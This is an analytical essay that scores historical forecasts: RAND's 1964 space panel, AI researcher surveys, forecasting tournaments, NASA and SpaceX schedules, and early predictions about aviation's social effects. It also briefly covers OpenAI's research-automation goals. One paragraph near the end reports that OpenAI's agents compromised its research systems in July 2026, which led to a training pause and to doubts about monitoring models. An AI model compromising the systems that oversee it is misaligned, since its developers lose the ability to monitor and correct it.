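The RAND panel had expected a Moon base in 1984, 20 years after its forecast. When that year came, NZPA-Reuter's *Man may be back on Moon by 2010* reported that James Beggs, the head of NASA, said Americans could return by 2010 to set up a permanent station. That was 26 years away, a longer wait than the panel had forecast. Harrison Schmitt, who had walked on the Moon in 1972, thought the Soviet Union might try to land someone on Mars or send a crew around it by October 1992.

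The 1996 book *Reality Check*, by Brad Wieners and David Pescovitz, averaged experts' predicted dates for more than 50 possible events, four of them about space. In a review for the National Space Society, also titled *Reality Check*, Skran (2026) calls this the Delphi method, although he describes the experts as answering in a single round.

| Event | Experts' answer in 1996 | What happened | Error ratio |
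|---|---|---|---|
| Working space station | 2004 | November 2000 | 0.5 |
| People on Mars | 2020 | Not yet | At least 1.25 |
| Solar power plant in orbit | Unlikely | Not yet | No date given |
| Contact with intelligent aliens | 2025 | Not yet | At least 1.03 |

The pattern is the same as in 1964. The experts were roughly right about the International Space Station, which several governments had already agreed to build, but too optimistic about Mars, which nobody had agreed to pay for. The most cautious forecast was that people would reach Mars in 2030. As a group, the experts expected a wait of 24 years, about the same as the RAND panel had expected 32 years earlier.

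Two of the book's four experts named 2025 and 2026 for contact with aliens, and the other two said contact was unlikely. "Unlikely" can't be averaged with a year, so the book's date reflected only the optimists. RAND's medians avoid this problem because an answer of "never" still counts as later than any year.

Skran thinks the book's experts are on course to be wrong about solar power plants in orbit. They thought launches would always cost too much, at about $100,000 per kilogram, but he puts the 2026 price at about $3,250. No such plant is in orbit, so their conclusion still stands even though their reason for it no longer holds. Skran is an officer of a society that campaigns for space settlement, and he expects launch prices to fall by another 90% within ten years.

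### Surveys of AI researchers

The largest expert forecasts of AI are surveys, in which people answer once without seeing anyone else's answers. This avoids the group pressure that worried Sackman, but it also means respondents can't exchange reasons. AI Impacts has repeated the 2016 survey of 352 researchers twice, and its 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents. Both repeats included the two questions about full automation whose answers had differed by 77 years in 2016.

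| Survey | Even chance that machines can do every task | Even chance that all occupations are automatable |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | About 2060 | About 2137 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The first date stayed the same for six years, then moved 13 years earlier in a single year. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the last two surveys. The second date moved 27 years later and then 48 years earlier, and in 2023 it was still 69 years after the first. The direction of the latest change is easier to trust than any of the dates. The expected date for the Moon base moved in the opposite direction, and was later by the time the base was due.

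The 2016 survey also asked about particular tasks, and some of those forecasts can now be scored:

| Task | Median date | What happened | Signed error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | About 2020 | A program beat top professionals in 2019 | −1 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | About 2022 | Not by 2022 | More than 0 |
| Write a good high-school essay | 2026 | By 2023 | −3 |
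| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | About 2050 | 2025 | −25 |

In 2022 the best laboratory robots folded 30 to 40 garments an hour, far fewer than a shop worker can fold. The researchers had overestimated progress in robot dexterity, and they underestimated progress in AI mathematics by decades. Like the space panel's, their forecasts were most accurate for tasks that people were already close to achieving.

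### The Forecasting Research Institute's panels

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make forecasts more accurate, held a tournament that was closer to Delphi. Its 169 participants included AI experts, experts on other risks, and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. They made forecasts alone, discussed them in teams, read other teams' arguments and revised their answers. Three of the questions asked how well AI would score on standard tests by mid-2025, and another asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. In 2025 the institute published the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened:

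| Result by July 2025 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters' median date for the gold medal was 2035, and the experts' was 2030. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the standard in July 2025, so the error ratios were about 0.2 for the superforecasters and 0.4 for the experts.

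The low probabilities on all four questions are weaker evidence of poor forecasting than they seem, because the questions overlap, as the RAND panel's Moon projects did. Anyone who underestimated how fast language models would improve was bound to do badly on all of them. The forecasters also didn't underestimate technology in general. They expected green hydrogen to be cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines to be capturing more carbon dioxide from the air than they were.

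Months of discussion did not bring the groups to agreement on the most serious question, whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The typical superforecaster ended with an estimate of 0.38%, and the typical AI expert with 3%. Given what happened to the RAND panel's narrow ranges, disagreement that remains after months of discussion probably reflects what experts know more accurately than a single date would, though a Delphi researcher might count it as a failure to reach consensus.

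The RAND panel also shows why the results from 2025 can't settle which group to believe about 2100. In 1970, the panel's record on Apollo and communications satellites would have seemed a good reason to trust its date for a Moon base. But its near-term forecasts tested whether the experts knew the current projects, while its later ones depended on whether anyone would start new projects. Scores on AI tests likewise measure what companies are already working towards, while transformative AI also depends on what other people do with the results.

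Expert panels can also struggle to keep up with what AI can already do. In another study, the institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity when AI would match a team of top virologists on a test about solving problems in the laboratory. Most thought this would happen after 2030. By the time the institute published their answers, in July 2025, tests had shown that OpenAI's o3 model, released that April, matched such a team.

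## Official schedules for spaceflight

The RAND panel of 1964 did best on projects for which NASA already had a timetable, so the timetables themselves might seem to be good forecasts. But a forecaster has to allow for everything that could stop an event from happening. Someone drawing up a schedule assumes that the project will have approval and money, and then works out how long the job should take. To turn a schedule into a forecast, we have to put back what it leaves out:

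chance of meeting the date = chance of getting the money × chance of finishing on time with the money

A plan with a 50% chance of being funded, and a 30% chance of finishing on time if it is, has a 15% chance of meeting its target date.

Publishing a schedule can also help a space agency win funding. A president who will leave office within eight years has little reason to pay for a landing twenty years away, so the agency has a motive to offer an early date.

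### A satellite by 1951

In 1946, the US Army Air Forces asked Project RAND, then part of the Douglas Aircraft Company, whether anyone could build a satellite. Its engineers replied within weeks in *Preliminary Design of an Experimental World-Circling Spaceship*. They estimated that the United States could launch a 500-pound satellite in about five years for $150 million.

Nobody approved the project, and the United States did not announce a satellite programme until July 1955. It launched its first satellite, Explorer 1, in January 1958, almost 12 years after the study instead of the predicted five, an error ratio of 2.3. But the country had no satellite programme for the first nine of those years, and once it had one, it took two and a half years to launch a satellite.

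Five years may still not have been a fair estimate in 1946. By 1955 the armed forces had spent heavily on missiles, and Explorer 1 was launched on a modified one, whereas RAND's engineers would have had to start with little more than the German V-2. But a single error figure is misleading for a schedule like this, because most of the delay came before the work began, and engineers had no special ability to predict it. Wernher von Braun's 1952 articles in *Collier's* were another attempt to win support by describing what could be done with enough money.

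### Two dates for the Moon

NASA finished its first long-range plan in December 1959. According to Logsdon's *The Evolution of U.S. Space Policy and Plans*, the plan put the first human flight to the Moon "beyond 1970" and assumed a budget that would rise gradually to $2.5 billion a year. NASA's head, Keith Glennan, told a Senate committee that the ten-year programme would cost $12 to $15 billion, as Astronautix's *NASA's Ten-Year Plan presented to Congress* records.

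The White House had not agreed to the Moon flight. In December 1960, a panel of scientific advisers told President Eisenhower that a landing would cost $26 to $38 billion on top of the cost of earlier flights, and could not happen until after 1975. Eisenhower replied that he "couldn't care less whether a man ever reached the moon". The next month, the Wiesner Committee told President-elect John F. Kennedy in its *Report to the President-Elect of the Ad Hoc Committee on Space* (1961) that no vehicle then under development could land people on the Moon and bring them back. The committee thought people would eventually explore the solar system, given "sufficient effort and money", but named no date.

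On 12 April 1961, Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth. Six weeks later, Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade. Rocket technology had barely changed since January, but Congress quickly added more than half a billion dollars to NASA's budget.

| | NASA's plan, 1959 | Kennedy's programme, 1961 |
|---|---|---|
| Date for the Moon | First flight after 1970 | Landing by the end of 1969 |
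| Highest annual budget | $2.5 billion | $5.25 billion (fiscal year 1965) |
| President's support | No | Yes |
| Outcome | Overtaken by Apollo | Landing in July 1969 |

Prices rose by only about 6% between 1960 and 1965, so Kennedy's programme had roughly twice the annual funding at its peak. The same agency, with many of the same engineers, reached the Moon at least six years sooner than Eisenhower's panel had thought possible. All of Apollo cost about $25 billion, slightly less than the panel's lowest estimate for the landing alone.

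The comparison can't isolate the effect of money, because Apollo also had a clear goal, a rival and a public promise to keep. Each further increase in funding would also have saved less time. In 1962 the head of the Apollo programme, Brainerd Holmes, wanted extra funds to land sooner. NASA's administrator, James Webb, argued that the rest of the space programme mattered too, and Kennedy sided with Webb.

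Apollo also met its date partly because Kennedy chose a generous one. Drafts of his speech gave 1967 as a possible date because it was the fiftieth anniversary of the Russian Revolution, when many people expected a major Soviet space feat. Logsdon writes that Kennedy's advisers persuaded him to leave a margin for unexpected delays. NASA needed that margin, because a fire killed three astronauts in January 1967 and the agency launched no crew for the next 21 months. If Kennedy had said 1967, the actual landing would have been more than a year and a half late.

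### Plans without the money

Webb had hesitated in 1961 because he wanted the White House and Congress to promise several years of support before he recommended anything ambitious. His successor, Thomas Paine, preferred to propose first and look for support afterwards. In the summer of 1969, Vice President Spiro Agnew called for a flight to Mars by the end of the century, and Paine asked von Braun to add an early Mars expedition to NASA's plans. Under von Braun's plan, twelve people would leave in November 1981, and six of them would spend 30 to 60 days on the surface in late 1982.

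Von Braun presented this plan on 4 August 1969 to the Space Task Group, which Agnew chaired. Robert Seamans, the Secretary of the Air Force and a former NASA official, represented the Secretary of Defense in the group and worried that the plan was politically unacceptable. President Nixon's aides then insisted that the group remove a 1982 landing from its recommendations, so that Nixon would not receive a proposal he could not accept. The final report mentioned only a landing before the end of the century. In March 1970 Nixon rejected even the least ambitious of the group's options.

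When the plan was made, NASA's budget had been falling since 1965. Webb told President Johnson in August 1966 that NASA had already begun the "liquidation of some of the capabilities we have built up", and two years later he took the first steps towards closing the Saturn rocket production line. Anyone who read the budgets in the summer of 1969 had good reason to doubt the Mars date, however convincing von Braun's engineering was.

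In 1989 President George H. W. Bush called for a return to the Moon and a flight to Mars, and in 1990 he set a deadline of 2019, the fiftieth anniversary of Apollo 11, for reaching Mars. NASA estimated the cost at around $500 billion over several decades, and Congress refused nearly all of it. In 2004 President George W. Bush proposed returning to the Moon by 2020. NASA started building rockets, but a 2009 review found that the programme had too little money for its goals, and President Obama cancelled most of it in 2010.

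| Plan | Goal | Date | What happened to the funding | Delay by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 1946 | American satellite | 1951 | Approval came nine years later | 7 years (final) |
| NASA, 1969 | People on Mars | 1982 | Nixon rejected the plan | At least 44 years |
| George H. W. Bush, 1990 | People on Mars | 2019 | Congress refused | At least 7 years |
| George W. Bush, 2004 | People on the Moon | 2020 | Too little, then cancelled | Almost 6 years so far |

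These delays are almost no evidence of how hard it is to reach Mars. The 1969 plan falls another year behind schedule every year because nobody is carrying it out.

The 2004 plan is harder to classify because its crew capsule, Orion, survived the cancellation. Bush had wanted Orion to carry people by 2014. It first did so in 2026, on Artemis II, which took a NASA crew around the Moon for the first time since 1972. Cancellation, redesign, limited budgets and technical trouble all contributed to the twelve-year delay, and there is no simple way to work out how much each one added.

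### How late funded programmes run

Programmes that kept their funding show how engineering alone affects a schedule. The table measures each programme starting from its first public commitment to a date.

| Programme | Commitment | Target | Achieved | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo landing | May 1961 | End of 1969 | July 1969 | 0.95 |
| First space shuttle flight | January 1972 | March 1978 | April 1981 | 1.5 |
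| Permanently crewed space station | January 1984 | January 1994 | November 2000 | 1.7 |
| First flight of the Space Launch System (SLS) rocket | October 2010 | End of 2016 | November 2022 | 1.9 |
| Artemis landing | March 2019 | End of 2024 | Not yet | At least 1.3 |

For the four finished programmes, the median ratio of actual to scheduled time is 1.6. Whatever happens to Artemis, the median for all five will lie between 1.5 and 1.7, so a funded NASA programme scheduled to deliver something in ten years has typically taken about sixteen.

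Five programmes are too few for a precise figure, and those counted as "funded" had varying degrees of support. Congress kept paying for the space station but repeatedly made NASA redesign it to save money, and in 1993 the House of Representatives came within one vote of ending it. The list also leaves out programmes that received money but never flew, such as the X-33 spaceplane, which NASA abandoned in 2001. The figure of 1.6 is therefore a minimum correction to a new schedule.

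A schedule also promises more than a first flight date. NASA delivered the shuttle about three years late, but the shuttle never came close to the promised flight rate. The White House budget office had forced NASA to justify the programme on economic grounds, which the agency had never done before for a major programme. NASA argued that savings on launches and satellites would more than repay the development cost. This depended on frequent flights, and planners in the early 1970s assumed about 50 a year. The shuttle's best year was 1985, with nine. Even then, each flight's share of fixed costs such as staff and launch pads was more than five times as large as it would have been at 50 flights.

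SpaceX, which Elon Musk founded in 2002, has had longer delays than NASA relative to its planned schedules, though usually shorter ones in years. New Space Economy (2026), a trade website, compared SpaceX's first announced dates with the actual dates. For seven new pieces of flight hardware or new uses of it, the median ratio was 3.1 and the median delay was 35 months.

| SpaceX milestone | First target | Achieved | Error ratio |
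|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 1 launch | Mid-2004 | March 2006 | 4.5 |
| Falcon 9 launch | Early 2007 | June 2010 | 3.2 |
| Dragon cargo capsule reaches the space station | September 2009 | May 2012 | 2.4 |
| Falcon Heavy launch | 2013 | February 2018 | 3.1 |
| First crew in a Dragon | 2017 | May 2020 | 2.0 |

New Space Economy's list contains one clear mistake. It dates the first orbital flight of Starship, SpaceX's giant rocket, to April 2023, when the vehicle blew up minutes after launch. Starship first reached orbit on 28 September 2026, according to AP's *SpaceX's supersized Starship launches into orbit for the first time* (2026), and SpaceX cut that flight short for safety. Correcting the date raises Starship's ratio from 2.1 to about 4.4, but it raises the median for all seven only from 3.1 to 3.2.

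The correction matters more for the website's conclusion that Musk's personal predictions were no more optimistic than official guidance. The website's median ratios were 2.7 for Musk and 2.8 for official guidance. With the right date for Starship, Musk's median rises to about 3.4. Each median is based on only four milestones, so this is weak evidence of a difference, but the data no longer support the claim that there is none.

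### The planning fallacy

In the 1970s, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this kind of error the planning fallacy. People tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when they know that similar projects ran late. They plan by listing the steps and estimating each, which Kahneman and Tversky called the inside view. This leaves out problems nobody has thought of yet.

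A schedule can also slip when every estimate in it is reasonable. Suppose a rocket needs ten parts, each with a 90% chance of being ready on time. The chance that all ten are ready is only 35% (0.9¹⁰). Finishing nine early doesn't help, because the rocket has to wait for the last.

In a 1994 study, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked psychology students to predict when they would finish their theses. The students expected to need 34 days on average and took 55. Even when they assumed everything would go as badly as possible, they predicted an average of only 49 days. The ratio of 55 to 34 is 1.6, the same as the median for NASA's finished programmes. So close a match must be partly chance, but the students were that late even though they had no budget to win. Honest optimism could therefore account for all of NASA's delays, and the delays don't prove that its managers offered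 dates they did not believe.

It is less convincing as an explanation of the dates for Mars in 1969, because Paine was openly trying to obtain a commitment.

The usual remedy is the outside view, which bases a forecast on how similar projects turned out instead of on the details of the new one. The Danish planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg developed this into reference class forecasting, in which planners multiply a new estimate by the typical overrun of similar past projects. Kennedy's advisers did something similar by instinct when they dropped 1967 as the target date for the Moon landing.

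### Artemis in late 2026

In March 2019 the Trump administration told NASA to put people back on the Moon by 2024, four years earlier than the agency had planned. NASA later moved the landing to 2025, then 2026, then 2027. In February 2026 its administrator, Jared Isaacman, announced there would be no landing in 2027, as Scientific American's *NASA scraps 2027 Artemis III moon landing in favor of 2028 mission* reported. NASA (2026) described this as continuity, saying that early 2028 had been the target since mid-2025. Artemis IV is now to make the landing instead of Artemis III, which will stay in Earth orbit and practise docking with one or both of the commercial landers that SpaceX and Blue Origin are building.

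NASA has also dropped a new upper stage and a new launch tower because both were running late. Cutting work can help a programme meet its date, but it makes the old and new schedules harder to compare.

Multiplying the original wait by 1.6 gives a landing in mid-2028, close to NASA's current target. Starting instead from the date NASA set in mid-2025 gives autumn 2029. The first calculation is more like those in the table, which all run from the first commitment, but the second may be more realistic because so much work remains. In *NASA's Human Landing System*, Creech lists demonstrations still to come, including uncrewed Moon landings and a transfer of propellant between spacecraft in orbit.

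Artemis III is already behind schedule. Isaacman told staff in September 2026 that it was about three months late and that a launch in the summer of 2027 was the "best-case scenario" (Sauers, 2026, *Artemis III delays could threaten landing on the moon in 2028*). A month later, NASA still had no firm launch date (Wall, 2026, *NASA lays out plan for Artemis 3 moon-lander test flight*). NASA hasn't chosen the lander either, and will wait until tests show which is the obvious choice (CBS News, 2026, *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing*). Even so, the agency was still keeping to its 2028 target in October (Beckinger, 2026, *NASA, Partners Accelerate Lander Development for 2028 Moon Missions*).

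The permanent base that RAND's experts expected by 1984 is further off. NASA plans to begin building one with the mission after the first landing, and Creech gives October 2032, the start of the 2033 fiscal year, as the earliest date for delivering a habitat.

### SpaceX's dates for Mars

| Announced | Goal | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Uncrewed Dragon capsule on Mars | 2018 | SpaceX cancelled it in 2017 |
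| 2016 | People on Mars | 2024 | Not yet |
| 2017 | Uncrewed Starship to Mars | 2022 | Not yet |
| 2020 | Uncrewed Starship to Mars | 2024 | Not yet |
| 2024 | Uncrewed Starship to Mars | 2026 | Not attempted |
| December 2026 | Uncrewed Starship on Mars | 2031–32 | Not due |

Kommersant's *Илон Маск надеется на посадку Starship на Марсе через пять-шесть лет* (2026) gives the latest date, reporting that Musk hopes to land Starship on Mars in five to six years. In February 2026, he had said that SpaceX would focus on building a city on the Moon, which might take less than ten years, while one on Mars would take more than twenty. He expects Starship to land on the Moon in late 2028.

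Part of the delay arises because Earth and Mars are well placed for a flight only about every 26 months, so a spacecraft that is a few weeks late may have to wait two years. But it is more worrying that the expected wait hasn't shortened. In 2017, Musk expected an uncrewed Starship to leave for Mars in five years. Nine years later, he expects one to land in five or six. The planned Artemis landing has also moved, by more than three years, but since 2019 the remaining wait has fallen from almost six years to between one and two, as it should for a late project that is getting closer.

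Jones (2026) notes in *SpaceX's Starship just turned 10 years old* that Starship has reached orbit but still has to demonstrate major capabilities before it can fly full missions to the Moon or Mars. SpaceX can set its own priorities, so money is a different obstacle for it than it was for NASA in 1969. But a company can put off a goal just as a government can, as Musk's February announcement shows.

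### OpenAI's dates for automating research

In October 2025 Sam Altman announced that OpenAI aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He presented these as goals more than predictions. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026) quotes him as saying of the first goal, "we think it is plausible", and he warned that the company might fail completely.

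On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first goal. It defined the intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By that definition, the error ratio is about 1, which is better than the ratio for any of the SpaceX milestones above.

The achievement is harder to check than a Moon landing because OpenAI chose the definition, made the measurements and announced the result. Altman had also said that the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs (the chips that train and run AI models), and OpenAI didn't mention that condition in September. Noam Brown told The Information in July that he would choose OpenAI's GPT-5.6 model over a human intern for most tasks, but he is a senior researcher at the company, not an independent source.

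OpenAI's own figures also show that people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. That is compatible with an intern working "under human direction", and many human interns need as much help. It would be too much help for the second goal, which Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, describes as a system that can handle whole research projects by itself. According to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, that system would also set its own research questions, but high-level planning still makes up a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents produce.

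In September, OpenAI kept the March 2028 date and reported strong progress towards it. Altman had announced the date 29 months in advance. Multiplying those 29 months by NASA's typical ratio of 1.6 would give September 2029, and multiplying them by SpaceX's 3.2 would give the middle of 2033.

It isn't clear that either ratio applies. Software developers don't have to wait for launch windows or replace a rocket after a failed experiment. New Space Economy gives only a few examples from xAI, Musk's AI company, which became part of SpaceX in 2026. The Grok 3 model took 2.2 times as long as announced, but was only two months late. Grok 5 was due by the end of 2025 and had not appeared by June 2026. The website's most impressive example is Colossus, a data centre that xAI built in 122 days, about a sixth of the industry's usual time. But the website doesn't compare this with a date xAI had announced,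 so it isn't evidence that xAI's schedules are accurate.

AI companies may also stop work on purpose, as NASA did when it grounded the shuttle for 32 months after the *Challenger* accident in 1986. In July 2026 OpenAI found that its agents had compromised its research systems, and it paused one type of training on its newest models for about two weeks. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects such slowdowns to become common because companies are losing confidence in their ability to monitor their models. Whether OpenAI meets its date of March 2028 depends on the number and length of these pauses as well as the speed of its research.

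## Forecasts of how flight would change society

Even if OpenAI has an automated researcher by March 2028, that won't show how soon AI will change the economy. Transformative AI is defined by its effect on the world, so the closest comparison from the history of flight is with forecasts of how people would use aircraft and rockets, and what would change as a result.

In the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The Winged Gospel*, the historian Joseph Corn writes that many Americans in the early twentieth century hoped and expected that the aeroplane would end war, that it would make society more equal and that every family would own one. Corn concludes that none of this had happened by 1950, although aviation had by then become central to both military and civilian life.

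### An end to war

People predicted how flight would affect war long before anyone could fly. In 1670 the Italian Jesuit Francesco Lana de Terzi wrote that airships could destroy houses, fortresses and cities from a safe height, according to Great Aviation Quotes. He foresaw bombing correctly, but concluded that God would never let such a machine succeed. In 1864 Victor Hugo wrote instead that flight would abolish all frontiers at once and that armies would vanish.

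In a 1917 letter in Smithsonian Education's *Flight's Future*, Orville Wright recalled that he and his brother had expected their invention to make further wars "practically impossible". They thought aeroplanes would show each side what the other was doing, so surprise attacks would fail. A country could then defeat an equal only by wearing it down, and no government would start a war on those terms.

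Orville thought the first part of the prediction had come true, because both sides in the First World War could see each other's movements and neither could win. But governments had gone to war anyway, and they kept fighting after they knew it would be a war of exhaustion. The brothers had also thought of the aeroplane as a scout and overlooked what it could do as a weapon. In December 1941, Japanese aircraft made a surprise attack on Pearl Harbor. The editor of *Flying* magazine had predicted in 1915 that the First World War would be the last great war, because aeroplanes would remove national rivalries within a decade.

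Wilbur Wright underrated the aeroplane as transport. In March 1909 he told an Illinois newspaper that no flying machine would ever go from New York to Paris, because no motor could run for four days without stopping. His four-day estimate implies a speed of less than 40 miles per hour, about what the Wrights' own machines could do. Charles Lindbergh made the flight in 1927 in 33 and a half hours. Wilbur also said that the flying machine would never be "a load-carrier", but by 1956 the world's airlines were flying about a billion ton-miles of cargo a year, according to the Aerospace Industries Association's *Aviation Facts and Figures 1957* (1957). He was right that the machine's eventual use was probably what people could "least predict".

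### A plane in every garage

The private aeroplane is a useful case because forecasters gave numbers and were largely right about the machine itself. American Heritage's *An Airplane In Every Garage* traces the idea to an 1890s article that called the future aeroplane the "horseless carriage of the next generation". People who had seen cars replace horses could easily imagine aeroplanes replacing cars.

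In November 1933 Eugene Vidal, the US government's director of aviation, announced a plan to spend half a million dollars developing an all-metal aeroplane that would sell for $700, about as much as a medium-priced car. He had asked some 34,000 pilots, student pilots and mechanics whether they would be interested, and most of the replies were favourable. But the metal alone would have cost $360. The price depended on mass production, and the country had only about 7,000 licensed planes, according to Time's *Aeronautics*. The plan collapsed when government lawyers refused to let Vidal use money meant for public works.

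Engineers did make flying easier. Fred Weick, who worked at a government aeronautical laboratory, designed a two-seater called the Ercoupe that would not spin. An ordinary aeroplane has a control stick or wheel for pitching and rolling, and pedals for the rudder. Weick removed the pedals and linked the rudder to the wheel, so a pilot could steer as if driving a car. Students commonly flew it alone after three or four hours of lessons, according to HistoryNet. But with the linked controls, if a gust lifted one wing during a landing, the pilot could not level the aeroplane without also turning it, which could be fatal.

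By 1945 many people expected a boom in aircraft ownership. The American Historical Association's *Will There Be a Plane in Every Garage?* (1945), a discussion pamphlet for the armed forces, reported a range of guesses, the highest more than twenty times the lowest. According to Parks (2013), in *The post-war bubble*, the Civil Aeronautics Administration forecast 400,000 registered aircraft by 1955, including 320,000 for personal and business use. American Heritage instead gives the agency's forecast as a range that went much higher.

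| Source of forecast, 1945 | Aircraft expected within about ten years |
|---|---|
| Lowest guess in the pamphlet | 20,000 |
| Highest guess in the pamphlet | 450,000 |
| Civil Aeronautics Administration (Parks) | 400,000 |
| Civil Aeronautics Administration (American Heritage) | 400,000 to 2 million |
| *Saturday Evening Post* | 3 to 15 million |
| **Actual US civil aircraft, January 1956** | **85,320, of which 60,432 were active** |

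The official who had earlier proposed the figure of 400,000 supported it by counting people who might be interested, including military pilots, mechanics, aircraft workers and teenagers taking aviation classes. Surveys also found interest, with 43.5% of professional and business people in one survey expecting to own a plane. These figures measured enthusiasm for flying, and few of the people counted had ever paid for an aircraft.

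The pamphlet's technical forecast was good. It predicted that a typical two-seater would have 65 to 75 horsepower and cost about $2,000. In 1946 most new two-seaters had 65 or 75 horsepower, and the best-received new model, from Cessna, had 85 and cost $2,495. The pamphlet also said family helicopters and flying cars were at least five or ten years away, which was sensibly cautious but still too optimistic.

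It also explained why few families would buy a plane. Running a $2,000 plane for 100 hours a year cost about $1,000, so seven years of ownership came to $9,000, as much as three or four cars in succession. That is almost $13 per hour of flight, or 13 cents a mile at 100 miles per hour, while airlines in 1945 charged an average of 5 cents a mile. An owner would have had to fly the plane and, even with both seats filled, would still have paid more per person than the airline fare.

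Above all, as the American Historical Association pointed out, a plane could go from St. Louis to Buffalo but could not take children to school or their parents to work or the shops. A family therefore needed a car but could manage without a plane. Most towns also had nowhere to land.

Americans bought 33,254 personal planes in 1946, and Macy's in New York sold one model, the Ercoupe. Sales fell to about 15,500 in 1947 and 3,500 in 1949. Manufacturers had reported 53,000 orders in early 1946, slightly more than their combined sales for 1946 and 1947, so the boom may have been little more than a backlog of wartime demand. WETA's *A Plane for Every Garage* (2016) puts the total number of Ercoupes at a little over 5,000.

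Parks blames the collapse partly on money, because returning soldiers faced layoffs and the cost of college. American Heritage notes that household appliances were selling well at the time, which counts against this explanation. The later record fits American Heritage's view better, since Americans became much richer and still did not buy planes in large numbers. Wood (2026), in *GA*, reports that the United States had 213,756 active general aviation aircraft in 2024. That is little more than half of what officials had forecast for 1955, even though general aviation includes business jets and nearly all other civil flying except the airlines.

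### Passengers instead of pilots

Demand for air travel grew rapidly between 1945 and 1955, but people bought airline tickets rather than their own planes. The number of passengers on US domestic airlines rose from 6.5 million to 38 million over that decade. An airline could spread the cost of a trained pilot, a maintenance crew and a large aircraft over dozens of passengers, none of whom had to learn to fly.

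Forecasters who predicted that aircraft would replace an existing service did better than those who predicted they would replace the car. The US Maritime Commission predicted before 1945 that aeroplanes would replace the great Atlantic liners, according to the American Historical Association's *How Free Are the Skyways?* (1945). 1956 was the first year in which more people crossed the Atlantic by air than by sea.

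Success then encouraged forecasts that were too high. In 1952 the Port of New York Authority predicted that five million helicopter passengers a year would be entering or leaving Manhattan by 1970, but traffic never came near that figure. In the 1960s the US government estimated that airlines would want about 500 supersonic airliners by 1990, and airlines reserved more than 100 from Boeing alone. Boeing built none, and only 14 Concordes entered airline service. Reserving an aircraft cost little compared with buying and running it, so the reservations, like the surveys of 1945, were weak evidence of demand.

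### What space was supposed to be good for

*The Practical Values of Space Exploration* (July 1960), a report by the staff of the US House Committee on Science and Astronautics, set out what taxpayers could expect for the $30 to $50 billion that the government might spend on space during the decade. The staff wrote the report to justify that spending, and advised readers that it was safer to err on the side of the enthusiasts. They warned against the kind of people who had thought Samuel Langley a fool for designing a flying machine, although Langley's full-sized machine had crashed on both attempts to fly it.

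The committee was right about satellites for communications and weather. It expected a worldwide communications system before 1970, and one was working in 1969. When the committee made its forecast, regular weather observations covered only a fifth of the globe, and it saw that satellites could cover the rest and so improve weather forecasts. Both uses had existing customers, such as telephone companies, farmers and airlines, and satellites improved on something they already used.

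It was wrong about most of the larger changes. It quoted an expert who thought the astronautics industry would be bigger than the world's car industry within about a decade. It also predicted that rockets would soon carry mail and passengers between places on Earth, and said that understanding the weather might lead to controlling it. It called the idea that space exploration might replace war a "reasonable hope", but said that nobody knew.

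One of its experts expected commercial space flight when launches cost about $100 a pound. Skran's price for 2026, about $3,250 per kilogram, is roughly $130 a pound in 1960 money, so the price has nearly reached that threshold 66 years later. Companies now sell launches and even a few seats, but most of their business is satellites, and nobody sends mail by rocket.

Satellite navigation was probably the most underrated benefit. The committee mentioned it only briefly, as a way to navigate quickly and accurately. Elsewhere it described radios the size of a lump of sugar and predicted that computers would shrink to a small fraction of their size. It did not imagine combining all three into a map that everyone could carry in a pocket.

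### Scoring the effects

| Forecast | Result |
|---|---|
| Hugo, 1864: flight will abolish armies and frontiers | Wrong |
| Wilbur Wright, 1909: aeroplanes will never carry loads | Wrong |
| *Flying*, 1915: no more great wars | Wrong |
| Maritime Commission, before 1945: aeroplanes will replace Atlantic liners | Correct |
| Civil Aeronautics Administration, 1945: 400,000 aircraft by 1955 | Almost five times too high |
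| Port of New York Authority, 1952: five million helicopter passengers by 1970 | Far too high |
| House committee, 1960: worldwide satellite communications by 1970 | Correct |
| House committee, 1960: better weather forecasts from satellites | Correct |
| Expert quoted by House committee, 1960: space industry bigger than car industry in about a decade | Wrong |
| US government, 1960s: 500 supersonic airliners by 1990 | Far too high |

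Only three of these ten forecasts came true, which fits the historian George Wise's finding that forecasters predict the effects of inventions less well than the inventions themselves. But these are forecasts that people remembered, so the proportion isn't a base rate.

The time from a first demonstration to a large effect also varied widely. Italian pilots dropped bombs eight years after the Wrights' first flight. Worldwide satellite communications took 12 years from Sputnik, but aeroplanes took 37 years after Alcock and Brown's crossing to overtake ships on the Atlantic. The family aeroplane has still not arrived after 123 years. No one could have predicted these delays from the date of the first flight alone.

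### Whether AI can speed up its own adoption

People who forecast AI also disagree about the gap between a working machine and its effects on society. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society more than technical progress will. They don't doubt that AI will keep improving quickly, and they call it transformative. Narayanan and Kapoor had made a similar case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, comparing AI to electricity and the internet.

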